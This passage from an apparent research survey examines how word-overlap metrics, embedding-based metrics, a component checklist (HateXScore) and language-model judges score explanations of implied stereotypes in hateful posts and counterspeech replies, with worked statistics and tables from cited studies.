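A few outputs reversed the meaning of a sarcastic or ironic post because the system took it literally. One post gave "don't be morbidly obese" as a dating rule for women, and the system generated "women shouldn't be skinny". If the reference had been "women should be skinny", this output would have scored 0.50 on BLEU-2. Such cases were rare, between one and seven in 200 for each system, but MixGen had the most and also the highest BLEU.

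### The same words in a different context

The examples so far assume that a post has a fixed set of implications, but a remark such as "your English is very good" can be an insult or a compliment depending on the context. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can tell the difference in their work on COBRA frames, a scheme for describing what a remark implies in a given context. They took about 1,000 remarks from a website that collects microaggressions (everyday comments that can carry a subtle insult) and had GPT-3.5 invent one harmless and one offensive context for each. For testing, they kept 172 remarks for which all three human annotators agreed about both contexts.

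One of the remarks is "Wow! You're so articulate!!" A white person who says this to a Black person in a professional setting may imply that Black people are not usually articulate. A professor who says it to a student in class may just be giving praise. GPT-3.5 inferred an insult to people of colour even where the context did not mention race. If the only reference came from an annotator who had imagined the first situation, GPT-3.5's output could match that reference word for word and still be wrong for the second situation.

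The test set also shows that no model could solve this from the text alone. A model that reads only the remark has to give the same answer for both contexts, so it gets exactly half of them right. Zhou and colleagues withheld the context from one of their models, and it scored 50%. Their best model, which had the context, reached 71.4%. The researchers chose these remarks because their meaning could change with the context, and most posts are less ambiguous.

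### The argument against overlap metrics

The case against using BLEU or ROUGE for implied statements can be set out in six steps.

1. A valid score should usually rank statements that express a post's bias above statements that do not.
2. Whether a statement expresses that bias depends on its group, attribute, polarity and fit to the post.
3. Changing one word can change the group, the attribute or the polarity, while a good paraphrase can keep all three and change every word.
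4. Overlap metrics count matching words without regard to which ones carry the claim, and they do not use the post at all.
5. Overlap metrics therefore rank some wrong statements above right ones.
6. This happens often enough, and affects some systems more than others, so that the scores can mislead the people who use them.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, and the worked examples show the fifth: "Men are less qualified" scores 0.71, while "female candidates do not meet the standard" scores zero. This is enough to show that the score is not safe for deciding whether a moderator should see a particular statement.

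Most researchers use the scores to compare systems over thousands of posts, so the sixth step matters most to them. A defender of the metrics could accept every example above and still argue that the scores are merely too low, or that the errors cancel out.

### Are the scores merely too low?

ElSherief and colleagues suspect that their own scores are too low. They print six GPT-2 outputs beside the references and consider all six aligned with them despite the different wording. If that were generally true, the metrics would understate the models' quality but might still rank them correctly. The table gives the six pairs, with the fourth output shortened, and the BLEU-2 score of each, counting "non-white" as one word.

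| Generated statement | Reference | BLEU-2 | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-white people are inferior | white people are superior to other races | 0.19 | mirror image |
| mexican people do not build things | mexicans are incompetent | 0 | close, but narrower |
| black people are inferior | black people can't survive without white people | 0.19 | broader |
| whites have been driven out … | minorities want to take over the world | 0 | no |
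| muslims are killers | muslims are violent | 0.58 | nearly, but stronger |
| white people are hated | non-whites hate whites | 0 | partly |

The first two pairs support their view. The second output deserves a score much higher than zero. ElSherief and colleagues call it a generalisation, but it is more specific than the reference and closer to the post, which tells Mexicans that they come to a white-majority country because they "couldn't build it".

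The others are weaker. The third post claims that Black people thrive only in white countries. The output, "black people are inferior", omits the dependence that makes the reference specific, and would fit almost any racist post about Black people. In the fourth pair, the output describes something that has supposedly happened to white people, while the reference is about minorities wanting power. ElSherief and colleagues describe the two as complementary, but either could be true without the other, so a score of zero seems right. The last output follows from its reference, since if non-whites hate whites then somebody hates white people, but it omits non-whites, the group the bias is about.

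So BLEU scores some of these outputs too low, and ElSherief and colleagues are too generous to others. BLEU also scores some outputs too high. "Muslims are killers" scores 0.58 here as a near match, but "muslims are terrorists" got the same score for the post about the election in Gaza, where Sap and colleagues judged it wrong. Adding a constant to every score would not separate the two.

Experts can be too lenient in the same way. Hoang and colleagues discuss a post that claims one never hears about white men raping women in Black neighbourhoods. The reference accuses Black people of raping white people. Their model wrote "White men are rapists", which they describe as even more accurate than the reference, although it accuses the opposite group. BLEU-2 correctly scores the model's statement zero, but only because the two sentences have no words in common.

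### Do the errors cancel out over a test set?

Random errors tend to cancel out, so a metric that scored some outputs too high and others too low by chance would still give nearly the same average over several thousand posts. The counts by Sridhar and Yang seem to support this defence of word-overlap metrics. The six systems rank in the same order by BLEU as by number of accurate outputs, except that GPT and GPT-2 swap places.

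The agreement is weaker when posts with blank references are excluded. MixGen has 15 more accurate outputs than Explicit overall, but only because it makes 20 fewer mistakes on posts with a blank reference. On posts that have a stereotype to explain, it makes 39 errors to Explicit's 34. Expert beats GPT by more than three points of BLEU but makes 53 errors on these posts to GPT's 49. Differences of four or five posts could be chance. Still, much of what BLEU measured here was whether a system correctly wrote nothing, which can be checked without comparing meanings.

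More generally, the errors may not be random. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, point out that ranking systems by average metric score assumes that a score of 0.5, for example, stands for the same quality whichever system produced the output. Formally, let f_k(m) be the average human rating of system k's outputs that have metric score m. The system's true quality is the average of f_k(m) over all its outputs, and the ranking assumes that f_k is the same function for every system. If one system's outputs are consistently better than their scores suggest, a larger test set won't correct the ranking.

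They tested the assumption on Chinese-to-English translations by 15 systems, using XCOMET, a neural metric that had done best in a 2023 comparison. Human scores were negative, with more points deducted for worse mistakes. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the system that people ranked first and −10.2 for the one they ranked last. XCOMET ranked that last system 12th. The metric's errors for the most overrated and most underrated systems differed by 2.8 points, while only 4.5 points separated the best system from the worst. These figures show that the effect can be large even for a metric that agrees well with people on individual sentences, but they don't show how large it is for BLEU, because XCOMET does not count shared words.

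The effect can arise with implied statements because a model fine-tuned on a dataset learns its template and common phrases, while a model given only instructions does not. Suppose a fine-tuned model is right about half of the posts, and scores 0.60 when it is right and 0.50 when it is wrong, because even its mistakes follow the template. Its average is 0.55. An untuned model that is right about 80% of the posts, but scores 0.30 when right and 0.10 when wrong, averages 0.26. The metric ranks the less accurate model higher, and scoring ten thousand more posts would make the averages more precise without correcting the ranking.

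Published results are consistent with this. Hoang and colleagues report BLEU-4 scores of 45 to 49 out of 100 on SBIC for fine-tuned models, against 0.36 for an untuned version of ChatGPT and 0.58 for the untuned Mistral-7B. The tuned models are unlikely to have explained the posts a hundred times better. Hoang and colleagues did not have people rate the untuned models' explanations, so the results don't show how good those explanations were. Part of the gap must come from format, because the scoring rule gives 100 points whenever a model correctly outputs the marker for "no explanation needed", and a model that averages less than one point can have earned almost none of these.

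Models can also score higher because they write like whoever wrote the references. In *HateMirage*, GPT-4 wrote the references, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, did surprisingly well against larger models. Kasu and colleagues point out that developers trained the Phi family partly under the influence of models like GPT-4, so Phi-3 may have scored well on ROUGE-L because of similar phrasing as well as good reasoning. They cannot say how much of its lead came from each.

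Word-overlap metrics can misrank even two versions of the same model. Zhou and colleagues trained one version to explain remarks without context and another with context, which they withheld during testing. The first scored higher on BLEU (33.0 against 31.0) and ROUGE-L (47.6 against 45.0), but people accepted more of the second's explanations (70.8% against 66.5%). The human comparison used only 100 examples and the gap is small, so it suggests that the metrics misranked the two versions but doesn't prove it.

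The defence therefore works best when the systems being compared share their training data, output format and handling of blanks, because f_k is then likely to be similar. Many researchers now want to compare a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, and the defence works worst for that comparison.

### Would more references solve the problem?

More references would help raise the scores of correct statements that are rated too low. Suppose a second annotator had written "female applicants do not meet the standard" for the hiring post. If the evaluator takes the best score over the references, the BLEU-2 score of "female candidates do not meet the standard" would then rise from zero to 0.76.

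But adding correct references does not lower the scores of wrong statements. "Men are less qualified" still scores at least 0.71 and "women are more qualified" at least 0.50, however many correct sentences the annotators add, and any new reference may raise those scores. Averaging over the references does not help either. With these two references, "women are less competent" and "men are less qualified" both fall to 0.35, so the correct statement and the wrong one are still tied.

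Better coverage would also require annotators to think of implications they now leave out, for every situation in which someone might have made the remark. Even then, a list of correct answers would not show which differences from it matter. An evaluator needs some way of comparing meanings to recognize that replacing "qualified" with "competent" is acceptable but replacing "women" with "men" is not.

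## Do automatic scores agree with human ratings?

Worked examples can show that an overlap metric makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them on ordinary output. To estimate that, researchers score a set of generated statements with the metric, have people rate the same statements, and check whether the statements with high ratings also get high scores.

### Correlation for statements and for systems

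The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It compares only the order of the items, so it doesn't matter that BLEU runs from 0 to 1 while the raters used a scale from 1 to 7. For n items without ties, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The table applies the formula to five statements about the post on hiring women. The reference for that post is "women are less qualified". The reader's ranking is invented, but most people would probably rank the statements similarly.

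| Generated statement | BLEU-2 | Rank by BLEU-2 | Rank by a careful reader | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women are less competent | 0.71 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| women are not less qualified | 0.63 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| women are more qualified | 0.50 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| women are inferior | 0.41 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| female candidates do not meet the standard | 0 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.30. These five statements include some of BLEU's worst cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how BLEU performs on a normal test set.

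Researchers can also average each system's metric scores and human ratings over all its outputs, then correlate the averages across systems. Random errors largely cancel in an average, so system-level correlations tend to be higher than sentence-level ones. But these comparisons usually include very few systems. Lin and Och's correlation of 0.77 between BLEU-4 and adequacy ratings came from eight translation systems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.96.

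Sridhar and Yang's error counts show how much such a correlation can depend on which outputs are counted. Ranking their six systems by BLEU and by number of accurate outputs gives a ρ of 0.94. If the second ranking instead uses the number of errors on posts that have a stereotype to explain, ρ falls to 0.66, a value six systems could easily produce by chance. A high correlation between systems also wouldn't help someone decide whether to show a moderator a particular statement, because that decision depends on the correlation for single statements.

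Researchers have long criticised overlap metrics in other kinds of text generation. Gao and Wan (2022), in *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, cite studies from 2008 to 2021 that found fault with the metrics for correlating poorly with human judgement in summarization, text simplification and checks of factual consistency. Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019), in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, pointed out that the metrics tend to give synonyms low scores and negated sentences high ones. They asked crowd workers for accurate, ambiguous and misleading descriptions of a colour. A score based on whether a listener could pick the right colour matched these three grades better than BLEU, ROUGE and two other overlap metrics. By 2022, metrics built on language models correlated better with human judgement on many tasks, although Gao and Wan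 noted that nobody had explained why.

### Ratings of implicit-hate explanations

Huang, Kwak and An (2023) ran the most direct test on implied statements in *Chain of Explanation*. They trained five small language models on Latent Hatred to explain why a tweet is hateful, and improved the results by telling the models the correct target group. BART did best. Its BLEU-1 score, which counts only single-word matches, was 43.2 without any extra information and 61.8 with the target group and some other prompts. Removing only the group lowered it to 45.5.

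The references name the group, so part of the BLEU-1 gain must come from the model repeating words it was given. BLEURT, a metric that compares meaning, rose by less, from 46.3 to 54.9. People rated only the references and the best model's output, so their ratings can't show whether the explanations improved as much as the BLEU-1 score did.

Reliable ratings were hard to get. Huang and colleagues asked raters to score each explanation from 1 to 7 on informativeness (how well it shows why readers would find the tweet hateful) and on clarity. They first used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose agreement was only 0.14 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then hired three experienced research assistants to rate 100 random explanations, and dropped 32 on which the raters disagreed too much. Alpha for the remaining 68 was 0.35.

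The references averaged 5.20 for informativeness and 4.53 for clarity, and BART's explanations averaged 4.48 and 4.34. The table shows how well seven of the eleven tested metrics correlated with the ratings. METEOR is an overlap metric that also counts synonyms and different endings of a word as matches. NUBIA uses several neural networks to estimate whether two sentences are interchangeable.

| Metric | ρ with informativeness | 95% interval for 68 items | ρ with clarity |
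|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.51 | 0.15 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.46 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.52 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 | 0.26 |
| NUBIA | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.35 |
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.41 |

The paper gives no intervals for the correlations. Those in the table come from Fisher's standard approximation, which converts a correlation r to a value z that behaves more like a normal variable:

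z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The evaluator adds 1.96/√(n − 3) to z and subtracts it from z to get the ends of the interval, then converts both ends back to correlations. For BLEU-1, z is 0.32 and the margin is 0.24, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.51. With only 68 items, the evaluator can't tell whether BLEU-1 is almost useless for single explanations or moderately informative.

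Some of the correlations may use fewer than 68 explanations. With 68, a correlation of 0.25 would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the paper marks BLEU-2's 0.25 as not significant. It also leaves a 0.27 unmarked and marks a 0.26. Either the table contains an error or some correlations do use fewer explanations, which would make their intervals even wider.

BLEURT's lead over BLEU-1 is only borderline significant, even though it looks large. Whether it passes the 5% threshold depends on how strongly the two metrics' scores correlate, which the paper doesn't report. At a correlation of 0.6 the lead just misses, and at 0.7 it passes. BERTScore's lead over ROUGE-L, 0.34 against 0.32, is too small to distinguish from chance at this sample size. So the study gives fair evidence that BLEURT and NUBIA are better than word overlap for this task, but no evidence that BERTScore is.

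### How noisy ratings limit the correlation

When raters disagree, no metric can agree closely with all of them. If three raters give the same explanation a 2, a 4 and a 6, even a perfect metric's score will differ from at least two of those ratings. Under the standard model of measurement error, the highest correlation a perfect metric could reach with the ratings is the square root of their reliability.

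Alpha describes the reliability of one rater, roughly speaking, and combining several raters improves on it. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability a of one:

ka / (1 + (k − 1)a)

For three raters and an alpha of 0.35, this gives 1.05/1.70, or 0.62. A perfect metric would therefore have reached a correlation of about 0.79, the square root of 0.62, with the assistants' ratings. Dividing the observed correlations by this ceiling estimates what each metric would have scored against noise-free ratings. BLEU-1 rises from 0.31 to 0.39 and BLEURT from 0.50 to 0.64.

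Noise in the ratings therefore explains some of BLEU-1's weak result, but not most of it. It would have mattered far more with the crowd workers. With three raters and an alpha of 0.14, the highest correlation any metric could be expected to reach is 0.57. A metric as good as BLEU-1 would then have an expected correlation of about 0.22, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 68 items. An evaluator who used only the crowd ratings might have concluded that BLEU is worthless here, when much of the problem was disagreement among the raters.

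These corrections are approximate. The formulas assume that the evaluator averages the ratings, but Huang and colleagues used medians. The alpha of 0.35 also describes only the 68 explanations left after they removed the 32 most contentious ones. The ceiling would have been lower on all 100, and nobody knows how well the metrics do on the 32, which may well be the subtle cases where an evaluator most needs help. The ceiling also doesn't account for mistakes the raters share. All three assistants could agree on a wrong rating because they missed the point of a joke in the same way.

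### Ratings of counterspeech

The evidence for counterspeech is weaker. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) had four language models write short replies to hateful messages, with and without relevant documents from the United Nations and the European Union, which made eight systems. Twenty-six volunteers rated 90 replies to ten messages. For each message, they rated one reply from every system and one from MT-CONAN, a dataset of replies that people wrote or edited. The metrics also used replies from MT-CONAN as their references.

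The volunteers rated each reply from 1 to 3 for relevance, factuality, cogency (whether its arguments are sound) and correctness (good grammar and no toxic language). They also said whether they thought it would be effective. The table shows Spearman correlations for the 90 replies. Its last column compares the eight systems' published average scores on all 5,003 messages in the dataset with the number of times volunteers called each system's replies effective.

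| Metric | Relevance | Factuality | Cogency | Correctness | Eight systems, effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | −0.26 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.77 |

None of the correlations for single replies is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With sixteen combinations of metric and rating, one or two will often look significant by chance, so the researchers applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The largest correlation was 0.36, between BLEU and correctness among the replies written without documents. Its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance, rose from 0.008 to 0.125 after the correction.

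This doesn't prove that the metrics are useless. Damo and colleagues warn that their sample may be too small, and a power calculation supports that concern. With 90 independent replies and sixteen tests, they would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. Nine replies to the same message aren't fully independent, so the real chance of missing it is probably higher. The interval for the correlation between BLEU and relevance runs from −0.09 to 0.32, which just includes the 0.31 that Huang and colleagues found between BLEU-1 and informativeness. The printed rating guidelines may also have made the ratings less reliable, because they swap the descriptions of the levels for factuality and cogency, although the examples are in the right place.

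The comparison of systems is stronger evidence against the metrics. Every model got lower BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore values when it had the documents, but volunteers called its replies effective more often. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, BLEU fell from 0.0105 to 0.0079 while the number of "effective" judgements rose from 148 to 191 out of 260. A researcher who relied on BLEU would have dropped the documents. The comparison covers only eight systems and ten messages, but the metrics disagreed with the volunteers for all four models.

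The references explain much of this. Volunteers gave these MT-CONAN replies the lowest average score on all four scales and called them effective only 48 times out of 260, compared with 109 times for the worst of the eight systems. A high overlap score in this study meant that a reply resembled the ones people liked least, so a metric that compared meaning better would not have helped.

METEOR is the exception, with a correlation of 0.95. It gives extra weight to recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, and so favours longer texts. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, replies written with documents were longer than those without. METEOR's scores may have matched the volunteers' ratings because it scored longer replies higher, while the volunteers were rewarding facts. If so, the agreement would disappear among replies of equal length.

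### How BERTScore and BLEURT compare meanings

BERTScore and BLEURT are meaning-based metrics. They compare texts using a language model such as BERT, which turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and a word's vector also depends on the sentence around it.

BERTScore matches words by comparing these vectors. For each word in the generated statement, it finds the most similar word in the reference and records their similarity, which is at most 1. The average of these similarities is the precision. Doing the same for each word in the reference gives the recall, and BERTScore usually combines the two in an F1 score, as ROUGE-L does. "Competent" can therefore score almost as high as an exact match for "qualified", while BLEU counts it as no match.

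BERTScore gives no special treatment to the words that carry the claim. Three of the four words in "women are more qualified" match the reference "women are less qualified" almost perfectly. "More" and "less" probably have similar vectors too, because they occur in much the same contexts. To use invented values, suppose the three repeated words match at 0.95 and "more" matches "less" at 0.85. The statement then scores 0.93, although it means the opposite of the reference. If the words of the correct paraphrase, "female candidates do not meet the standard", find partial matches averaging 0.80, it scores lower. "Men are less qualified" would probably also score too high, because "men" and "women" appear in similar contexts. To avoid the problem, BERTScore would have to give "more" and "less" a much lower similarity.

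Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT feeds both sentences into the model together and uses a final layer to output a single score. Its developers trained it on artificially altered sentences, then on human ratings of machine translations. It can therefore learn that one "not" matters more than several changed adjectives, if its training data contains enough examples of raters penalizing that mistake. This may be why its scores agreed more closely with the research assistants' ratings than BERTScore's did. But BLEURT is harder to inspect, because it doesn't produce a list of matched words that shows where a score came from.

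A correlation with general ratings can't show whether either metric separates a negation or a changed target group from a harmless paraphrase, because it combines all kinds of differences. A direct test would use matched statements that differ only in the group or the polarity. Neither Huang and colleagues nor *Tox-BART* includes such a test, so anyone who wants to use these metrics on implied statements should run one first. A few dozen sentences like those about hiring would be enough to find a serious fault.

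### When BERTScore and BLEU disagree

The two kinds of metric produced opposite results in *Tox-BART*. The paper compares its system, a fine-tuned BART that also receives toxicity scores for the post, with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers just asked GPT-3.5 to name the stereotype in a few simple words.

| Measure | Paper's system | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC: BLEU | 64.9 | 37.5 |
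| SBIC: ROUGE-L | 63.8 | 15.4 |
| SBIC: BERTScore | 64.5 | 90.1 |
| Latent Hatred: BLEU | 41.9 | 33.6 |
| Latent Hatred: ROUGE-L | 26.3 | 10.4 |
| Latent Hatred: BERTScore | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| People, SBIC: specificity (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.27 |
| People, SBIC: similarity to reference (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 2.78 |
| People, SBIC: right target group | 78% | 49% |

On SBIC, the paper's system scores far higher than the other system on BLEU but far lower on BERTScore. Twenty people rated both systems' output for 17 SBIC posts without knowing which system had written it, and they favored the paper's system, in line with BLEU. They also rated its output slightly higher for fluency and coherence. Their ratings of similarity to the reference are the most relevant, because BERTScore is meant to estimate that similarity.

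One of the posts is a joke that science will fly you to Mars and religion will fly you into a skyscraper. The paper's system wrote "muslims are terrorists". GPT-3.5 wrote "Science = Mars, Religion = Skyscraper", which names no group and explains nothing. For a post accusing Black people of shoplifting, GPT-3.5 wrote "Racist stereotype about black people". *Tox-BART* suggests that BERTScore rewards such answers because general words about race are close in meaning to the references, even when the answer leaves out the stereotype.

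That explanation is plausible, but it can't account for a gap of 25 points. On Latent Hatred the two systems' BERTScores are almost equal, and judging by the other metrics, GPT-3.5 was no less vague there. BERTScore rarely gives two English sentences a low score. In the counterspeech study, replies with a BLEU of about 0.01 still averaged a BERTScore of about 0.85. An average as low as 64.5 out of 100 is unlikely unless many outputs score close to zero, as blank outputs probably would. The paper's system seems to have left many SBIC posts blank, since several weakened versions of it have scores typical of a model that writes almost nothing.

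If that is right, BERTScore on SBIC partly measured how often a system wrote anything at all. BLEU's agreement with the raters is also suspect, because a system could apparently get about 63 BLEU on SBIC by writing nothing. Latent Hatred allows a fairer comparison. The paper's system still scores higher there on BLEU and ROUGE-L, but by a smaller margin, and the two systems' BERTScores are nearly equal. Nobody rated the Latent Hatred outputs, however, so it is unknown which metric agrees better with human raters on that dataset.

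The human result also rests on only 17 posts. Having twenty raters makes the average rating for each post more precise, but it doesn't make the sample of online posts any larger. If the paper's standard deviations describe variation between posts, the 0.69-point difference in similarity to the reference has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 1.41. The advantage in naming the target group is clearer, at 29 percentage points with an interval from about 5 to 52. Comparing the two systems post by post might narrow these intervals, but the paper doesn't give the figures needed to do that.

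The selection wasn't fully random either. The researchers drew posts at random, then read each post and its reference and chose the final ones to spare the volunteers the worst material. They did this without looking at the systems' output, so they couldn't have chosen posts because a particular system did well on them. Still, the remaining posts may have been milder or easier to explain than the rest. The case is a good reason to distrust BERTScore when it disagrees with the other evidence, but it is weak evidence for preferring BLEU in general.

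### Social bias inside the metrics

A metric built on a language model can also pick up the stereotypes in that model's training text. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested this by taking pairs of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase about a person's identity and scoring them against a reference that doesn't mention identity. In one reference, a carpenter makes a desk for a clerk because the clerk needs one. One candidate calls the clerk "she" in the second half of the sentence, and the other uses "he". The reference doesn't give the clerk's gender, so a fair metric should score both the same. BERTScore gave 70 to "she" and 39 to "he", on a scale where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest scores in the test set.

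The table shows the average size of the gap within a pair, on the same scale.

| What differs between the two sentences | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 20.9 |
| Race | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 17.1 |
| Physical appearance | 0.9 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Age | 2.4 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 16.5 |
| Socioeconomic status | 2.8 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |

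The overlap metrics show almost no gap for gender, because "he" and "she" are equally absent from the reference. Their gaps for age and socioeconomic status are larger, since those substitutions changed more words. BLEURT agreed most closely with the research assistants who rated hate explanations, and it has the largest gaps here for all six attributes.

These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they include cases where the metric favoured the less stereotyped sentence. When the researchers let opposite gaps cancel, the gender figure fell from 7.0 to 4.4 for BERTScore and from 27.1 to 7.9 for another version of BLEURT. Both figures are still well above the 0.1 to 0.2 of the overlap metrics.

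Gao and Wan found a more consistent bias in BLEURT. They took image captions that mention only men, made a female version of each, and compared both with references that don't mention gender. BLEURT scored the male version higher in 90% to 97% of pairs, depending on the dataset and on how they combined the references. BLEU and ROUGE scored the two versions the same every time. The average difference in BLEURT was small, for example 0.339 against 0.325 in one dataset, so it would seldom change the ranking of two systems with very different scores, but it could when the scores are close and one system writes about men more often.

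Neither study used implied statements, for which the consequences could be different and perhaps worse. The most common error Sridhar and Yang found was naming the right group but the wrong stereotype, or one that was too general. A metric that has learned to associate Muslims with terrorism might score "muslims are terrorists" too highly when the post implies something else about Muslims. This is a guess based on how the metrics work, but it is easy to test by pairing each group in a dataset with both familiar and unfamiliar stereotypes.

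Some of the bias can be removed. *BERTScore is Unfair* added small trainable layers to one version of BLEURT and trained it to give both sentences in a pair the same score. The gender gap fell from 30.0 to 10.5, and the metric's correlation with human ratings of translations rose from 0.77 to 0.81. For implied statements, though, a metric still has to distinguish between groups. BLEU treats "he" and "she" alike for the same reason that it gives "men are less qualified" and "women are less competent" the same score. An evaluator needs a metric that penalizes the wrong group only when the reference names a group.

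### Checking the parts of an explanation

Another approach is to drop the reference and check whether an explanation has the parts it needs. Hu and Lee do this with HateXScore, which averages four scores between 0 and 1:

- Conclusion: the explanation says whether the post is hateful.
- Quotation: it quotes part of the post, and hiding those words changes the model's estimate of how likely the post is to be hateful. The size of the change is the score.
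- Target group: it names a group from a list of protected groups and connects that group to the hateful content. Users can choose the United Nations list, a platform's own list or one they write themselves.
- Consistency: a verdict of "hateful" comes with a quotation score of at least 0.3 and a named group.

This catches faults that a similarity score could easily miss. One explanation contained the slur "white trash", quoted from a post, and a statement that it targets white people. It scored 1. The score fell to 0.5 when Hu and Lee changed the quotation to "white bubble", which isn't in the post, and also when they kept the original quotation but removed the mention of white people. BERTScore would probably have changed little with either change.

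To validate HateXScore, Hu and Lee had three experts judge 600 explanations by GPT-4o in English and Chinese. Agreement among the experts, corrected for chance with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.758 on the quotation check and 0.731 on the target group. Adding HateXScore as a fourth rater raised these figures to 0.783 and 0.746, so it agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. The similarity metrics did worse on single explanations and replies, where their highest correlation with human ratings was 0.50, although kappa and correlation are different measures.

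The comparison somewhat favors HateXScore because its questions are easier. Whether an explanation names the right group is almost a factual question, while rating informativeness from 1 to 7 requires much more judgment. The experts also could judge only whether the quoted words looked relevant, not whether hiding them would change the model's estimate. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the program chooses relevant quotations than that it correctly measures how those words affect the estimate.

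People validated only two of the four checks. Hu and Lee argue that the other two don't need human labels because they follow mechanically from the text and the first results. This is true for testing whether the program applies its rules correctly, but it leaves open whether the rules are good. The printed formulas conflict for posts that the model calls harmless. The quotation check gives an explanation of such a post a high score when the quoted words have little effect, but the consistency check requires that score to be below 0.3. The averages in the paper are hard to reconcile with this requirement, so the program probably doesn't follow the formulas as printed.

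There is some evidence that the total score is also useful. When GPT-4o's verdict contradicted the dataset's label, the experts agreed with the model 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time if it scored 0.5 or less. A platform could use the score to choose which labels to recheck.

However, HateXScore can't replace BLEU for implied statements in their current form. "Black people are worth less" contains no verdict or quotation, so it would earn credit only for naming the group and score 0.25. "Black people are criminals" would score the same. Even a full explanation that wrongly said the rainbow joke calls Black people criminals could pass all four checks, because none of them tests whether the stereotype is correctly identified.

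## Language models as judges of biased text

To check whether an explanation identifies the right stereotype, a reader must understand both the post and the explanation. Researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or label another model's output, to do this.

### How researchers set up a judge

The prompt usually contains the text to judge, the post it responds to and a rubric describing what the scores mean. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, three small models scored counterspeech from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The prompt included instructions to treat the hateful post only as context, use the full scale and avoid defaulting to high scores. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (Jones, Mo and colleagues, 2024) took the five aspects of its rubric from the guidelines of organisations that specialise in counterspeech.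 Its judges gave written feedback as well as scores.

For the hiring post, a judge given a reference would decide whether the generated statement makes the same claim as "women are less qualified". If there is no reference, the judge has to decide whether the post implies the statement. It can then credit a correct implication that no annotator thought of, but it may also accept a familiar stereotype that doesn't fit the post.

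Some language model judges compare two outputs instead of scoring one. This avoids having to define the difference between a 3 and a 4, but the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, and the preferred output may still be bad.

In principle, a language model judge can catch the paraphrases and reversals that word counts miss, because it processes whole sentences together with written criteria. Researchers can write a rubric that treats a different group or an added "not" as an error but accepts a synonym. One of the judges in *CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) works much like this. It compares a biased opinion with a model's answer and decides whether the answer enforces, agrees with, is neutral towards or negates the opinion. Given "women are less qualified" and "women are more qualified", it should choose "negates". However, the tests that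 follow used counterspeech, stories and conversations, so their results apply to implied statements only by analogy.

### Twelve judges compared with experts

In November 2026, Alali and colleagues published a test of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as judges of counterspeech. They used 1,400 human-written replies from CSEval that experts had already scored. Each model scored the replies for relevance, coherence (whether the arguments are specific and fit together), aggressiveness and suitableness (whether someone could post the reply without editing it). The models also compared 454 pairs of replies to the same message and 7,047 pairs of replies to different messages about the same group, with the option of calling a tie.

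Alali and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that gives every reply the experts' most common score gets a kappa of zero, however often it is right. For single scores, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement twice as much as a one-point disagreement. The table shows the best result for each quality. The last three columns use pairs of replies to the same message.

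| Quality | Single scores, with experts | Pairs, with experts | Pairs derived from single scores, with experts | Pairs, between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Coherence | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Suitableness | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

These figures are low, and they still overstate how well the models usually judge, because each of the first three columns shows the best of 36 combinations of model and prompt. Across all four qualities, only 38 of 144 combinations agreed with the experts' single scores better than random scoring plausibly could, and none of the 38 were for suitableness.

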